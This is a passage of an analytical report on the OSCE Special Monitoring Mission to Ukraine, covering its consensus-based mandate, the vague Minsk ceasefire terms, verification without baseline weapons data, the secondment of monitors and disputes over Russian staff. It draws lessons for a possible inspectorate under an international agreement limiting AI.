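# The OSCE Special Monitoring Mission to Ukraine and the limits of multinational monitors

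## The war in eastern Ukraine and the mission sent to watch it

The OSCE Special Monitoring Mission to Ukraine was an unarmed civilian mission that observed and reported on security there from March 2014 until the spring of 2022. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) set it up to calm a political crisis. Within weeks an armed conflict broke out in the eastern regions of Donetsk and Luhansk, and the mission's main work became watching a ceasefire that rarely held for long. Its monitors came from more than 40 states, including Russia, which backed the forces fighting the Ukrainian government.

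The mission is therefore a long and well-documented case in which a state with a stake in the monitors' findings also had a say in their mandate and had citizens on their staff. An international inspectorate for an agreement limiting artificial intelligence (AI) would probably face the same problem, since it would inspect its own member states.

### The OSCE and the rule of consensus

The OSCE has 57 participating States in Europe, Central Asia and North America, including Russia, Ukraine and the United States. Their representatives meet in Vienna in the Permanent Council, which created the mission, renewed its mandate and set its budget. A different state chairs the organisation each year (Switzerland did in 2014). The chair appoints the heads of field missions and has some executive authority, but the Council decides whether to start or continue a mission.

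The Council decides by consensus, which the OSCE's rules of procedure define as "the absence of any objection expressed by a participating State". This is slightly easier to reach than unanimity, which implies a yes from every state, as the U.S. Helsinki Commission (2017), a government body that follows the OSCE, points out. A state with misgivings can let a decision pass and attach a statement of how it interprets the text. Four states, including Russia and Ukraine, did so when the Council created the mission.

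The same rule allows any one of the 57 states to stop a decision. An exception from the early 1990s, "consensus minus one", covers cases of "clear, gross and uncorrected" violations of OSCE commitments. The OSCE's Parliamentary Assembly has also suggested an "approximate consensus" of 90 per cent of the states, provided they pay 90 per cent of the contributions. Ordinary consensus still applied to the mission. Its mandate always carried an end date, first after six months and later after a year, so any state could close it by objecting to the next renewal. Ukrinform's *Mandate of OSCE SMM to eastern Ukraine extended by one year* (2021) reported that the Council agreed the last extension on the day the old mandate ran out. A year later Russia objected, according to the UK government's *Russia blocks decision on the mandate extension of OSCE's Special Monitoring Mission* (2022), and the mission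 had to close.

The OSCE's *Status under international law* describes OSCE decisions as politically but not legally binding, and the organisation has no legal status under international law. A state that obstructed the monitors was breaking a political promise to the other members, but the OSCE had no treaty to enforce against it.

### From the protests in Kyiv to war in the east

In November 2013 Ukraine's president, Viktor Yanukovych, put off an association and free trade agreement with the European Union that Russia opposed. Large protests followed on Maidan square in Kyiv. Yanukovych left office in late February 2014, and an interim government took over. Russia gained control of the southern peninsula of Crimea and formally annexed it on 18 March. Three days later, after almost three weeks of bargaining, the OSCE's Permanent Council agreed to send monitors.

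The first monitors reached Kyiv within 24 hours and found a tense but mostly peaceful country. John Crosby, who ran the mission's operations at the start, dates the change to 6 April 2014 in *A Peaceful Presence*, the OSCE's study of the mission's first five years. That day crowds of thousands in Donetsk, Luhansk and Kharkiv turned violent and broke into government buildings. Police later retook the building in Kharkiv. In the other two regions armed men went on to take town after town, and by the summer the monitors were reporting tanks, heavy artillery and rocket launchers. The downing of Malaysia Airlines flight 17 over the area on 17 July killed all 298 people on board.

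The OSCE called the forces that held this territory "armed formations", a term that leaves open who commanded them. *Presence without Power* (Friedrich and Mackiewicz, 2025) recounts that Russia denied direct involvement and maintained that the forces in Donetsk and Luhansk alone were responsible. Ukraine and most Western governments considered Russia a party to the conflict. The UK government's *UK intervention in response to Ambassadors Cevik and Grau*, for example, asked Russia to use its influence over "the armed formations it backs".

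The OSCE did not formally treat Russia as one of the two sides in the conflict. Härtel, Pisarenko and Umland (2021) argue in *The OSCE's Special Monitoring Mission to Ukraine* that this let Moscow take part in decisions about the conflict on different terms from Kyiv. They also see a benefit, because the presence of Russia and its citizens made the mission more acceptable to the armed formations, whose permission it needed every day.

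Russia was also a negotiating party in the Normandy format, the talks between France, Germany, Russia and Ukraine, but presented itself as a mediator in the Trilateral Contact Group, where Russian and Ukrainian representatives met under an OSCE chair. Härtel and colleagues think the group's make-up undercut that claim, because a body of two countries and the OSCE implies that the two countries are the parties to the conflict. Russia has fought Ukraine openly since the full-scale invasion of February 2022, but for the eight years before that, its denial that it was a party shaped the ceasefire terms and the mission's working conditions.

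### What the Minsk agreements asked for

The ceasefire came out of talks in Minsk, the capital of Belarus. A Protocol of 5 September 2014 and a Memorandum of 19 September called for an end to the fighting and for the departure of foreign armed formations, equipment and mercenaries from Ukraine. They assigned the OSCE to monitor both, along with the Ukrainian-Russian border. Under the Memorandum, each side was to pull back weapons of more than 100 mm calibre at least 15 km from the contact line between them, which would leave a strip at least 30 km wide without heavy guns. The contact line was 482 km long.

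A week after the Memorandum, Ukraine and Russia set up a Joint Centre for Control and Co-ordination, with about 75 officers from each country, to help keep the ceasefire. Russia's participation was odd, since it said it was not involved in the war.

The ceasefire collapsed in January 2015. The armed formations captured what was left of Donetsk airport and advanced on Debaltseve, a road and rail junction. A third document, the Package of Measures of 12 February 2015, again provided for a ceasefire and the withdrawal of heavy weapons. The OSCE was to verify the withdrawal from the first day, using satellites, drones and radar if necessary. The document's political provisions included local elections in the areas outside government control, a special legal status for those areas, and the return of the border to Ukrainian control. The parties never agreed on the order of these steps.

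The members of the Trilateral Contact Group signed all three documents, and two senior figures from the armed formations added their initials in a personal capacity. No head of state signed, and Friedrich and Mackiewicz write that this left the status of the agreements unclear from the start. They also note that Ukraine negotiated under heavy military pressure and that critics widely regard the terms as favourable to Russia. The UN Security Council endorsed the Package five days after it was signed.

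After Debaltseve, the contact line moved little. Fighting settled into trench-like positions at known hotspots, where the monitors regularly recorded hundreds and sometimes thousands of ceasefire violations a day.

### The size of the mission

The founding decision provided for 100 monitors and, as Naharnet reported at the time, up to 400 more if the situation required them. The mission had 358 monitors by the end of 2014. In March 2015 the Council raised the ceiling to 1,000, which the mission never reached. The U.S. Helsinki Commission counted 634 on 18 November 2015, and an OSCE fact sheet (2016) gives almost 700 for December 2016, nearly 600 of them in the Donetsk and Luhansk regions. The OSCE's five-year study puts the later strength at roughly 800 monitors out of about 1,400 staff. Friedrich and Mackiewicz give almost 700 monitors, from 44 states, and more than 1,300 staff towards the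 end.

Most of the mission's staff who were not monitors were Ukrainians who worked as language assistants, administrators and advisers. Most of the international members were seconded, meaning that a national government selected them and lent them to the OSCE. That government could also call them home, as the OSCE (2022) explained on 13 February 2022, when several governments were recalling theirs.

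The head office was in Kyiv, and monitoring teams worked from ten cities: Chernivtsi, Dnipro, Donetsk, Ivano-Frankivsk, Kharkiv, Kherson, Kyiv, Luhansk, Lviv and Odesa. In the east the mission added patrol hubs and, from September 2015, small forward bases near the contact line, where monitors took turns living.

The mission was large by the OSCE's standards. Its 2016 budget was almost 99 million euros, compared with 141 million for the organisation's other field operations and institutions, according to Peško in *The OSCE's Engagement in Response to the Crisis in Ukraine*. For April 2017 to March 2018 the Permanent Council approved 105.5 million euros (OSCE, 2017). Friedrich and Mackiewicz found that the mission used only 60 per cent of its planned budget in 2016, while field teams went short of funds for local projects. They attribute this to an administration that could not keep up with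 the mission's growth.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 March 2014 | The Permanent Council creates the mission for six months |
| May 2014 | Armed groups abduct eight monitors and hold them for about a month |
| September 2014 | Negotiators sign the Minsk Protocol and Memorandum |
| 23 October 2014 | The mission begins long-range drone flights |
| 12 February 2015 | Negotiators sign the Package of Measures |
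| 12 March 2015 | The Council allows up to 1,000 monitors and moves to yearly mandates |
| 21 September 2016 | The sides agree to pull forces apart in three small pilot areas |
| 23 April 2017 | An explosion, probably of an anti-tank mine, kills the paramedic Joseph Stone on patrol |
| 19 December 2017 | Russia's officers leave the Joint Centre |
| 31 March 2021 | The Council renews the mandate for the last time |
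| 24 February 2022 | Russia launches its full-scale invasion |
| 31 March 2022 | The Council fails to agree on a renewal |
| April 2022 | The OSCE announces the mission's closure |

### A monitor's day

Monitors worked in small groups, in shifts, seven days a week. In the east they patrolled in armoured cars, supported by the mission's own radio network, 14 paramedics and eight armoured ambulances. The mission had 148 armoured cars in 2015 (Neukirch, 2016). A patrol drove to a village, a checkpoint or a vantage point near the contact line and wrote down what it saw and heard. On 11 August 2016, for instance, monitors in Avdiivka, a government-held town 17 km north of Donetsk, heard 25 explosions of a kind they could not determine. They also heard numerous bursts of small-arms and heavy-machine-gun fire, which they estimated to be 3 to 5 km away, between south and south-east.

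Much of the patrols' work was inspecting storage sites for withdrawn weapons, asking residents about damage to their houses, and standing by during local truces while crews repaired power lines. Patrols did not normally go out at night, when the shooting was often heaviest, because they had no safety guarantees.

The teams passed their observations to Kyiv, where a reporting unit compiled them. Officials in Vienna checked the text before the OSCE published it in English, Ukrainian and Russian. From 2014 to 2019 the mission carried out 133,923 patrols, more than 60 a day, and published 2,075 reports.

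### Monitoring, verification and attribution

Monitoring means observing and reporting, while verification means checking observations against an obligation or an inventory that a party has declared. Verifying weapons depends on baseline information, which is the party's own declaration of what it holds and where.

A patrol that finds eight howitzers in a yard behind the front and reports them is monitoring. If the army had declared ten howitzers at that yard, with their serial numbers, the patrol could also verify the declaration and report that two were missing. Without the declaration, nobody can tell whether eight is the right number, or whether the same guns were firing at the front the night before.

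The mission was mostly in this second position. A September 2015 Addendum to the Package of Measures required the sides to provide baseline information, but four years after the Package itself they still had not. The OSCE concludes that the mission could monitor weapons declared as withdrawn but not verify them.

Friedrich and Mackiewicz use "verification" more loosely, to describe how the mission established the facts about particular incidents. The monitors verified a great deal in that sense, since a patrol could visit a shelled house and confirm the damage. The stricter sense matters for any agreement limiting what the parties may possess.

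Attribution means stating which side committed a violation. A patrol that hears mortar fire can note the direction of the sound and estimate the distance, but it needs further evidence to say whose mortar it was, and it has to assign blame to say that the crew broke the ceasefire by firing. The mission published the details it could establish and declined to assign blame. Diplomats in the Permanent Council then used its reports to accuse one another.

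## What the mandate and the ceasefire terms let monitors establish

The OSCE's 57 states wrote the monitors' mandate in March 2014, when Ukraine was in political crisis, and never revised its tasks to fit the war that followed. Negotiators in Minsk wrote the ceasefire terms during that war, from September 2014 onwards. Both the mandate and the ceasefire terms left out things monitors need to tell whether someone has kept a promise.

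### Permanent Council Decision No. 1117

The Permanent Council created the mission with Decision No. 1117, under which it was to help reduce tensions and to support the OSCE's principles across Ukraine. The OSCE (2020), in a survey of its field operations, lists seven tasks:

- gather information and report on the security situation;
- establish and report facts about specific incidents, including alleged violations of OSCE principles;
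- monitor and support respect for human rights, including those of national minorities;
- make contact with authorities at every level, civil society, ethnic and religious groups, and residents;
- facilitate dialogue on the ground to reduce tensions;
- report any restriction on the monitors' freedom of movement, or any other impediment to their work;
- co-ordinate with other OSCE bodies and co-operate with the United Nations, the Council of Europe and others.

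The list of tasks does not mention a ceasefire, weapons or a contact line, because none of these was yet an issue. The monitors' later ceasefire work was based mostly on the tasks of gathering information and establishing facts, neither of which required them to say who was responsible.

The dialogue task was a deliberate addition. Other observation missions often have no authority to step in and calm a situation, and the OSCE credits this clause with letting monitors build trust with local people. It also concedes that the decision gave little guidance on how to carry out the tasks. The mission's leaders never wrote an implementation plan, the standard document that turns a mandate into concrete jobs. Friedrich and Mackiewicz found that some monitors were unsure what they were supposed to do, and at times could not explain to people living near the contact line why they were there.

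The duty to report impediments was useful because a patrol that met a closed road could report the closure even though it had not seen what lay beyond. All 57 OSCE states, including Russia, had agreed to this duty in advance. According to Neukirch's *The Special Monitoring Mission to Ukraine in Its Second Year*, the mission covered restrictions on its movement in a separate section of its daily reports.

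The decision also entitled the monitors to "safe and secure access" throughout Ukraine, but the mission could not enforce this. It had no legal status in the country until Ukraine and the OSCE signed a memorandum on 14 April 2014, and before then it could not open a bank account, sign contracts or import armoured vehicles. The monitors' privileges and immunities took effect only on 13 June, more than two weeks after armed groups had abducted eight of them. The memorandum was an agreement with Ukraine alone, and the armed groups had made no similar promise.

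The Council renewed the mandate eight times, changing the budget and the maximum number of monitors but not the mission's tasks. The first renewal came two months before the mandate was due to expire, the 2016 renewal six weeks before, the 2019 renewal two days before, and the 2021 renewal with no time to spare. On 31 March 2022, the day the mandate lapsed, Russia's envoy complained that his government's position had "still not been fully heard or really understood" (Lukashevich 2022, *On the mandate and budget of the OSCE Special Monitoring Mission*).

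### Three weeks of bargaining

Switzerland, as chair, circulated a first draft of the mandate on 4 March 2014. Russia at first refused to take part in the talks. Thomas Greminger, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the Permanent Council, recalls in the OSCE's five-year study that Switzerland's foreign minister, Didier Burkhalter, won over President Vladimir Putin by arguing that a mission could help protect Ukraine's Russian-speaking minority. Burkhalter also held Switzerland's rotating presidency, which helped because he could speak to Putin and the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, as a head of state.

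Lamberto Zannier, then the OSCE's secretary general, recalls that Russia also wanted its nationals to be able to serve. He also recalls that the European Union was considering its own mission. Russia could not have vetoed that mission, but Zannier thought it would arrive too late and might be unwelcome in eastern Ukraine.

The hardest question was where the monitors could go. Russia was annexing Crimea during the talks, and Moscow would not accept wording that included the peninsula, nor Kyiv wording that excluded it. With strong backing from Berlin, the interim government in Kyiv agreed to leave the question open by using what Greminger calls "an ambiguous definition of the geographical scope". Even so, the talks stalled several times, and foreign ministers and heads of state had to intervene.

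The final text named ten cities where monitors would be based, none of them in Crimea, and gave the monitors access throughout Ukraine without defining Ukraine's borders. Any change to the list of cities would need another Council decision, so Russia could have blocked an office in Crimea even if the access clause covered Crimea.

### Crimea and the interpretative statements

States can attach notes, called interpretative statements, to an OSCE decision. These go into the record with the decision but do not alter its text. *Permanent Council Decision No. 1117* has four, from Ukraine, the United States, Canada and Russia.

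Reuters' *OSCE extraordinary meeting to decide on monitors for Ukraine* (2014) reported that Washington and Moscow disagreed about whether the mission could enter Crimea on the day the Council adopted the mandate. The text gave some support to each reading. That October, the Russian Foreign Ministry accused the monitors of exceeding their mandate by trying to assess conditions in Crimea. Its spokesman said the mandate listed ten Ukrainian cities and no Russian regions, according to RIA Novosti's *Crimea Not in OSCE Monitors' Mandate* (2014). Andrey Kelin, then Russia's OSCE envoy, told a press event the following April that Russia had made its position clear both when the Council adopted the mandate and when it extended it, TASS reported.

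Canada relied on the access clause in its statement on the 2018 renewal, published by the OSCE (2018). It expected the mission to have access throughout Ukraine "as defined in the Constitution of Ukraine", which includes Crimea. Ann Linde, Sweden's foreign minister and the OSCE's chair, took a similar view in 2021. She told parliamentarians that the mandate covered all of Ukraine "without restriction", as reported in Ukrinform's *OSCE Chairperson-in-Office reminds that Crimea is Ukraine*.

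The same four states attached statements again at the first renewal, as the OSCE's *Permanent Council Decision No. 1129* records. The practice continued at later renewals, and by 2020 there were six statements, including one on behalf of the European Union, according to the OSCE's *1263rd Special Plenary Meeting of the Permanent Council*. Russia used similar language about other OSCE work in the country. When the Council renewed a separate project office in Ukraine in December 2021, Russia's statement, published by the OSCE (2021), referred to "political and legal realities" that had existed since 21 March 2014, the day the Council created the monitoring mission.

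In practice Russia's reading prevailed because Russia controlled the peninsula. The statements let 57 governments agree to a mission without any of them conceding the point about Crimea, but they did not give monitors access to it.

### A ceasefire that nobody defined

On 2 July 2014 the foreign ministers of France, Germany, Russia and Ukraine called for a ceasefire that the mission would monitor "in line with its mandate". Two months later the negotiators in Minsk gave it that job. Because the chief monitor, Ertuğrul Apakan, also chaired the Minsk working group on security, the mission's leaders were careful to insist that they could accept tasks from Minsk only if these fell within Decision 1117. The decision was broad enough to allow the new work. Friedrich and Mackiewicz write that the 57 OSCE states avoided updating it mainly because they feared they could not all agree again.

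The definition of a violation therefore had to come from the Minsk agreements, but they did not provide one. Alexander Hug, Apakan's deputy, has pointed out that the agreements used phrases such as "ban on firing" and "comprehensive ceasefire", mostly without further explanation. The mission needed a working rule, and Neukirch, then an OSCE official, describes the mission as monitoring "the non-use of weapons by the sides". By that standard, it documented more than 1.5 million violations between 2016 and 2021.

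The rule is simple to apply, but it covers very different events. A soldier firing on a training range near the front is using a weapon but not attacking anyone. The sides addressed such training only in March 2016, when they agreed to stop live-fire exercises near the contact line. They did not publish the text of the agreement, and the OSCE found that compliance stayed low.

The battle for Debaltseve moved the contact line, and from then on the signatories also disputed its location. The OSCE's maps show separate lines for September 2014 and February 2015 and mark the later ones as estimates. The length figures also differ, from 482 km for the original line to the 420 km that Neukirch gives for 2015.

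This mattered because the rules required heavy weapons to stay a minimum distance behind the line. Suppose the two sides draw the line 3 km apart at some point. A howitzer that is 16 km behind one version may be only 13 km behind the other, so it would comply with a 15 km limit under the first and breach it under the second. A patrol could record the gun's exact co-ordinates and still have no agreed way to tell whether it was in breach.

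### Heavy weapons without a list

Apakan asked both sides for the baseline information the mission needed about the weapons they were pulling back, the routes they would take and where they would assemble them. Neukirch reports that the mission got into a number of the holding areas, and could return to them, but never received the information.

Both sides had reason to refuse, since they were still shelling each other and the enemy could have used a list of guns and their locations to choose targets. The mission tried to ease this worry by leaving the number, type and location of stored weapons out of its public reports. Neukirch thinks the same worry explains why neither side wanted the Joint Centre, where Russian and Ukrainian officers worked together, to have any part in verifying the withdrawal. In Neukirch's view, having the sides check each other's weapons remained the right long-term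 goal but was impossible while the fighting went on.

Without lists from the sides, the mission kept its own running inventories of the weapons they declared withdrawn and of those its monitors later found in or near the forbidden areas. A patrol returning to a storage site could compare the weapons there with earlier patrols' records and report any that were missing. The inventories were a sensible substitute, and Neukirch considers them enough to show that neither side fully met its obligations.

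The monitors could prove particular violations but could not certify compliance, even if one side had complied in full. A tank inside the forbidden zone is evidence of a breach however many tanks a side has, but without knowing the total, nobody can confirm that the side has withdrawn them all. The OSCE was also concerned that the sides were rotating weapons through areas they should have left.

Part of the problem was that the February 2015 Package contained no detailed obligation for the sides to declare their weapons. The Addendum added one, but only for tanks, artillery of up to 100 mm and mortars of up to 120 mm, so the sides made no equally explicit promise to declare their largest guns. They also did not keep the promise they had made, although Apakan wrote to the signatories repeatedly.

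### The open border

Even an accurate list would have gone out of date if new weapons could arrive from Russia. Friedrich and Mackiewicz note that the negotiators dropped the OSCE's border-monitoring role from the February 2015 Package. Ukraine had lost control of about 400 km of the roughly 2,000 km border. The mission could use satellite images to trace some, but not all, movements of troops and equipment across that stretch. Friedrich and Mackiewicz add that the mission ended up watching government-held areas more closely than the places where much of the conflict was taking place.

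A second OSCE mission worked on the Russian side of the border. Russia invited observers to two of its checkpoints, Gukovo and Donetsk (a Russian crossing, not the Ukrainian city), and the Permanent Council sent them under Decision No. 1130 of 24 July 2014. They were to report on the situation at the checkpoints and on movements across the border there. The group, based in the nearby town of Kamensk-Shakhtinsky, started with 16 observers and soon grew to 22. They worked in teams around the clock.

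The mission's narrow mandate was a greater weakness than its small size. The observers could monitor only two border crossings, so a convoy could avoid them and pass unobserved, and observations at Gukovo could not establish what was happening a few kilometres up the border. Interfax-Ukraine's *Mandate of OSCE mission at Donetsk and Gukovo border checkpoints extended* reported an early renewal that left these terms unchanged. Friedrich and Mackiewicz add that the observers' access was severely impaired even at the two crossings.

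The Council first extended the checkpoint mission a month at a time, then usually for three or four months. In September 2021 Russia, which had asked for the mission, refused a further extension, and the observers left. The OSCE says 22 observers remained at the end. Six months later, the larger mission's mandate also lapsed because Russia refused to extend it.

### Who was supposed to act

If a patrol established a clear breach, somebody still had to get the gun moved or the firing stopped. The most likely candidate was the Joint Centre for Control and Co-ordination, but according to the OSCE, it never had clear terms of reference. Unlike the joint military commissions that other ceasefires have had, it had no defined role in settling incidents.

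The Centre's officers did some useful work, negotiating the practical terms and timetable for withdrawing heavy weapons. Later agreements also made them responsible for helping to maintain the ceasefire, keeping the monitors safe and responding quickly when someone blocked a patrol. The mission publicly appealed to this last duty. Interfax-Ukraine's *OSCE mission again complains about limited access to all sections* quotes it asking the Centre for help with access and mine clearance.

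But the officers did not produce a common account of events. Russian and Ukrainian staff recorded violations in separate logs, as their own sides reported them, and Neukirch notes that the Centre did not verify the entries. In January 2015 its headquarters in Debaltseve came under shelling, and it later moved to Soledar. The two contingents eventually ended up on opposite sides of the contact line. The mission set up a liaison team in April 2016, which helped a little.

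On 19 December 2017 the Russian officers at the Centre left Ukraine. Much of the work of arranging local truces for repair crews then fell to the mission, whose monitors had no authority over any soldier. The Centre had been ineffective, but its officers could speak to their own armies. The OSCE found that its break-up worsened both security and the repair of water and power lines.

The only body above the Joint Centre was the Trilateral Contact Group. The Addendum on weapons and the 2016 decision on pulling forces apart allowed the group to hold emergency meetings after a serious violation. Participants could discuss the violation, but the meetings carried no penalty. The group had no fixed rules for setting its agenda or recording its decisions, and people who attended told Friedrich and Mackiewicz that it kept going over the same points. Russia would also raise individual violations at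 every level, up to telephone calls between heads of state, which used up time the leaders might have spent on the political dispute.

The OSCE concludes that those who broke the rules faced few consequences, even when the mission had clear evidence. Apakan wrote to the signatories asking for maps of mined areas, which his patrols needed for their safety, and sent a reminder almost a year later. He received no reply to either letter. A former member of the mission told Friedrich and Mackiewicz that "it didn't matter how many violations were recorded" without political follow-up. They argue that the OSCE states partly compensated for this by sending more monitors, which felt like action but did not address the problem.

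### Whether vagueness was worth it

Diplomats who worked on the mandate tend to defend its vagueness. The OSCE calls it "constructive diplomatic ambiguity" and believes there would have been no consensus without it. The broad list of tasks also proved useful later, when monitors used it to take on monitoring the ceasefire, help investigators reach the wreckage of flight 17, and arrange local truces so that engineers could repair pipes and cables. *Localized Ceasefires* (2025) notes that these truces were not part of the original mandate. With a narrower mandate, the mission might have had to seek permission in Vienna each time, and any of the 57 states could have refused.

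Critics focus more on the Minsk terms. Kristian Åtland, whom Friedrich and Mackiewicz quote, accepts that vague language may have been the only way to get an agreement, but says it later "became an obstacle to the agreements' implementation" because the parties had irreconcilable views of what they had signed. Friedrich and Mackiewicz prefer a short, precise political text with a detailed technical annex. They advise negotiators to decide beforehand how vague a deal can be and still be worth signing. Swissinfo reports that ceasefire researchers Aly Verjee and Valerie Sticher also think clear terms and credible monitoring can improve compliance, provided the arrangements fit the political realities.

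Considering the mandate and the ceasefire terms separately resolves much of the disagreement. Monitors can adapt when their mandate is vague, but they need clear ceasefire terms because those are the standard they apply to the parties. The mandate's ambiguity over Crimea kept the mission out of that region but made the rest of its work possible, which looks like a fair trade. Leaving "violation" undefined for seven years spared the negotiators an argument in September 2014, but any other benefit is harder to find.

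Even so, precise terms would not have been enough. The Addendum was specific about baseline information, and the sides ignored it. The 2016 decision on pulling forces apart applied to just three small areas, and in two of them, Zolote and Petrivske, the sides declared disengagement complete within weeks and then gradually moved back in. The more exact texts did make the mission's findings clearer. A side that kept its inventory secret had previously only been declining a request from the chief monitor, but after the Addendum it was breaking a written commitment, which the mission could establish without field observation.

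## Who the monitors were and the dispute over Russian nationals

Governments, including Russia's, lent the mission almost all of its monitors through an arrangement called secondment. Ukrainian critics complained about the Russian monitors from 2014 onwards, and much of the dispute is about how secondment works.

### How a secondment worked

Governments sought out and nominated candidates for secondment to the OSCE, which interviewed them and could choose only from the nominees. In Kyiv Post's *OSCE’s impartiality questioned as monitor turns out to be ex-Russian intelligence officer* (2015), OSCE media officer Shiv Sharma said that the recruitment procedure was rigorous, but that the OSCE had to "rely on the good will of a participating state" to put forward qualified candidates. Härtel and colleagues write that Ukraine could not choose which Russians came, but could refuse entry to an individual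 if it had well-founded suspicions.

The OSCE paid seconded monitors an allowance for board and lodging, and each government decided whether to add a salary. Monitors doing the same work could therefore earn very different amounts, which caused resentment.

Once in Ukraine, monitors took their orders from the mission. Friedrich and Mackiewicz found that at one point more than eight layers of management separated a monitor from the OSCE's headquarters in Vienna. Home governments could still recall their monitors at any time, and they also had a part in dismissals. When the mission removed a Russian monitor in 2015, Hug, its deputy chief, said it had done so "in coordination with its seconding state", according to UNIAN's *OSCE misbehaving Russian observer dismissed from Ukraine mission*.

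### Quick to arrive, slow to replace

The first monitors to arrive were mostly existing OSCE staff, although Friedrich and Mackiewicz credit secondment with getting monitors to Ukraine quickly. The OSCE kept a roster of staff willing to deploy in a crisis, and within four days it had sent 32 people from its Secretariat and nine from other field missions. On 2 April 2014, after two days of training in Kyiv, 18 monitors seconded by governments left for five cities, and new groups then arrived every three days. By the end of April, seconded staff had replaced most of the first arrivals, according to the OSCE.

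Posts later took much longer to fill. *Preparing for Future OSCE Missions* (Wittkowsky 2022), which drew on the experience of German monitors, found that the mission almost always had a backlog of vacancies. In Kyiv Post's *OSCE Red Tape and Staff Shortages Have Hampered Donbas War Monitoring*, current and former monitors complained of staff shortages and weak leadership. Slow recruitment may be one reason the mission never reached its authorised size.

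Most of the first monitors were civilians with experience in areas such as human rights and policy advice. As the fighting spread, governments sent more former soldiers and police officers, and by October 2015 they made up more than half of the monitors. Former staff told Friedrich and Mackiewicz that too many monitors now had military backgrounds. Yet the mission did not accept serving soldiers, who would have known more about particular weapons systems.

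The mission also had trouble finding people who could interpret drone images. Governments had few such specialists on their lists of candidates, and the pay was too low to attract others. Meanwhile, some highly qualified monitors spent their time driving armoured vehicles. The mission was partly to blame for this mismatch. Wittkowsky found that its job descriptions included academic requirements that were unnecessary for field work. The mission also kept telling governments that it urgently needed human rights specialists, when its own practice showed that it did not.

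The mission had too few women, and the OSCE could do little about it because it could choose only from the people governments nominated. Rasa Ostrauskaite, the European Union's ambassador to the OSCE, recalls in the OSCE's five-year study that governments put forward very few women. Apakan, the chief monitor, appealed to them several times to nominate more. The shortage affected the monitoring because some residents would speak openly only to a woman.

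The mission also struggled to discipline its staff. Dismissing a seconded monitor could offend the government that had sent them, and the mission had no clear rules for holding staff to account. Managers often moved poor performers to another team or region instead. The mission also had too few capable managers, and one team leader in the east was at times responsible for up to 400 monitors. Wittkowsky adds that governments filled the top posts through political bargaining, which produced leaders with long diplomatic careers but little preparation for running an organisation of 1,200 people.

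Governments also differed in how much danger they would accept for their citizens, and most became more cautious after the paramedic Joseph Stone died in April 2017. Some restricted where their monitors could go, and Friedrich and Mackiewicz report that a few monitors received recall orders while on patrol. Team leaders planning visits to front-line villages therefore had to consider monitors' nationalities as well as their skills. The governments had some reason to worry, since Wittkowsky describes widespread complaints about badly maintained vehicles, inadequate protective gear and broken radios.

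### Russia's place on the staff

Before it agreed to the mission, Russia asked how many of its nationals could serve. Zannier, the OSCE's secretary general at the time, told the Russian ambassador that the number would be proportional to Russia's contribution to the OSCE budget. He writes that this "seemed enough to finally lift Russia's objection", and that Switzerland, as chair, could then request the formal start of planning.

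Besides the promise, pressure from the European Union probably helped persuade Moscow. Härtel and colleagues quote the analyst Johan Engvall, who says that EU leaders announced on 20 March 2014 that they would send their own observers if the OSCE did not agree on a mission within days. Russia accepted the OSCE mission the next day. Zannier's assurance seems to have brought Russia into the planning, but the EU's ultimatum better explains the timing of its final agreement.

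The Russian contingent was fairly small. The Kyiv Post counted 32 Russians among the 591 monitors in October 2015, or just over 5 per cent. Michael Bociurkiw, the mission's spokesman, put the number at about 35 out of nearly 600 in RFE/RL's *That Time A Russian OSCE Monitor In Ukraine Got Drunk*. With more than 40 countries taking part, Russia had over twice the average number of monitors but was far from dominating the mission. The contingent may have grown later. Härtel and colleagues cite a January 2020 article by InformNapalm, a Ukrainian volunteer group, headlined "More Russians among OSCE observers in Donbas".

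Russians also served in the more dangerous parts of the country. One was among the eight monitors whom armed groups abducted in May 2014, and another worked in Sievierodonetsk, a government-held city in the Luhansk region. Friedrich and Mackiewicz mention no rule that barred Russians from particular posts or documents.

This mattered because monitors learned things the mission did not publish, such as the details of stored weapons. If a monitor who had inspected a Ukrainian storage site reported to Moscow, Russia would have the details the mission was trying to withhold.

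### What the 2015 dismissal showed

On 27 October 2015 the Ukrainian television channel 1+1 broadcast footage of a Russian monitor in Sievierodonetsk, Maksim Udovichenko. In one clip he told an elderly woman that Ukraine was rubbish and that great Russia was nearby. In another, secretly filmed in a hotel room, he held a bottle of beer and appeared drunk. He said he was a retired lieutenant colonel in the special forces and had commanded a unit in Chechnya in 1994.

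The channel also gave the Kyiv Post footage in which he called himself an officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, and seemed to threaten a journalist. He said he had served in the GRU's 24th special forces brigade and retired in 2010.

Udovichenko said that joining the mission was easy and that he only had to register with the Foreign Ministry and attend an interview, according to Ukrinform's *OSCE observer from Russia admits he is a Russian intelligence officer*. The agency reported that neither Ukraine's Foreign Ministry nor its security service, the SBU, had discovered his background. Ukraine had the right to refuse individual monitors, but could make little use of it if it did not know their backgrounds.

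The mission dismissed him for abusing alcohol and failing to act professionally and impartially, Bociurkiw told RFE/RL. Some Ukrainian media accused him of spying, but the mission did not. The footage showed that he was hostile to the country he was monitoring and that he claimed to have worked in military intelligence, but not that he still worked for the GRU in 2015 or had passed on any information.

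Other monitors had military careers too. Hug told reporters that the mission needed some monitors with a military background, and Russia, like other states, could meet that need by sending retired officers. The OSCE had no obvious way to tell which of these officers still had ties to an intelligence service.

Other cases also involved open partiality more than proven spying. In 2014 the Ukrainian military analyst Dmytro Tymchuk published a screenshot of the Russian embassy's website that listed one of the monitors as an embassy employee. He said that Russian propaganda had used the monitor's comments against Ukrainian troops and that people suspected the monitor of spying. The screenshot, if genuine, showed a link to the Russian state but not espionage. In 2016 the mission dismissed monitors who had apparently attended the wedding of a fighter from the armed formations. Härtel and colleagues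 also report that an officer who had openly expressed anti-Ukrainian views was dismissed in 2019. A headline they cite identifies him as Russian.

There is little public evidence for wider claims. Friedrich and Mackiewicz write that "many, if not all" of the Russian monitors were under suspicion of spying, and cite Härtel and colleagues. Härtel and colleagues rely on coverage of the Udovichenko affair, an opinion article, and a 2017 interview with a Ukrainian major general who was sure that every Russian officer in the mission worked for the GRU or the Federal Security Service (FSB). These sources show that the suspicion was common, but not how many Russian monitors were spies. The number may have been large, since a competent spy would not have behaved like Udovichenko.

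### The leak of 2018

A more serious allegation came in mid-July 2018, when the German broadcaster ARD reported that Russian intelligence had obtained internal mission documents, including files on hundreds of staff members. The documents came from a spy, probably a staff member, according to RFE/RL's *OSCE's Ukraine Observer Mission 'Concerned' About Reported Russian Spy Leak*. DW identified the agency as the FSB.

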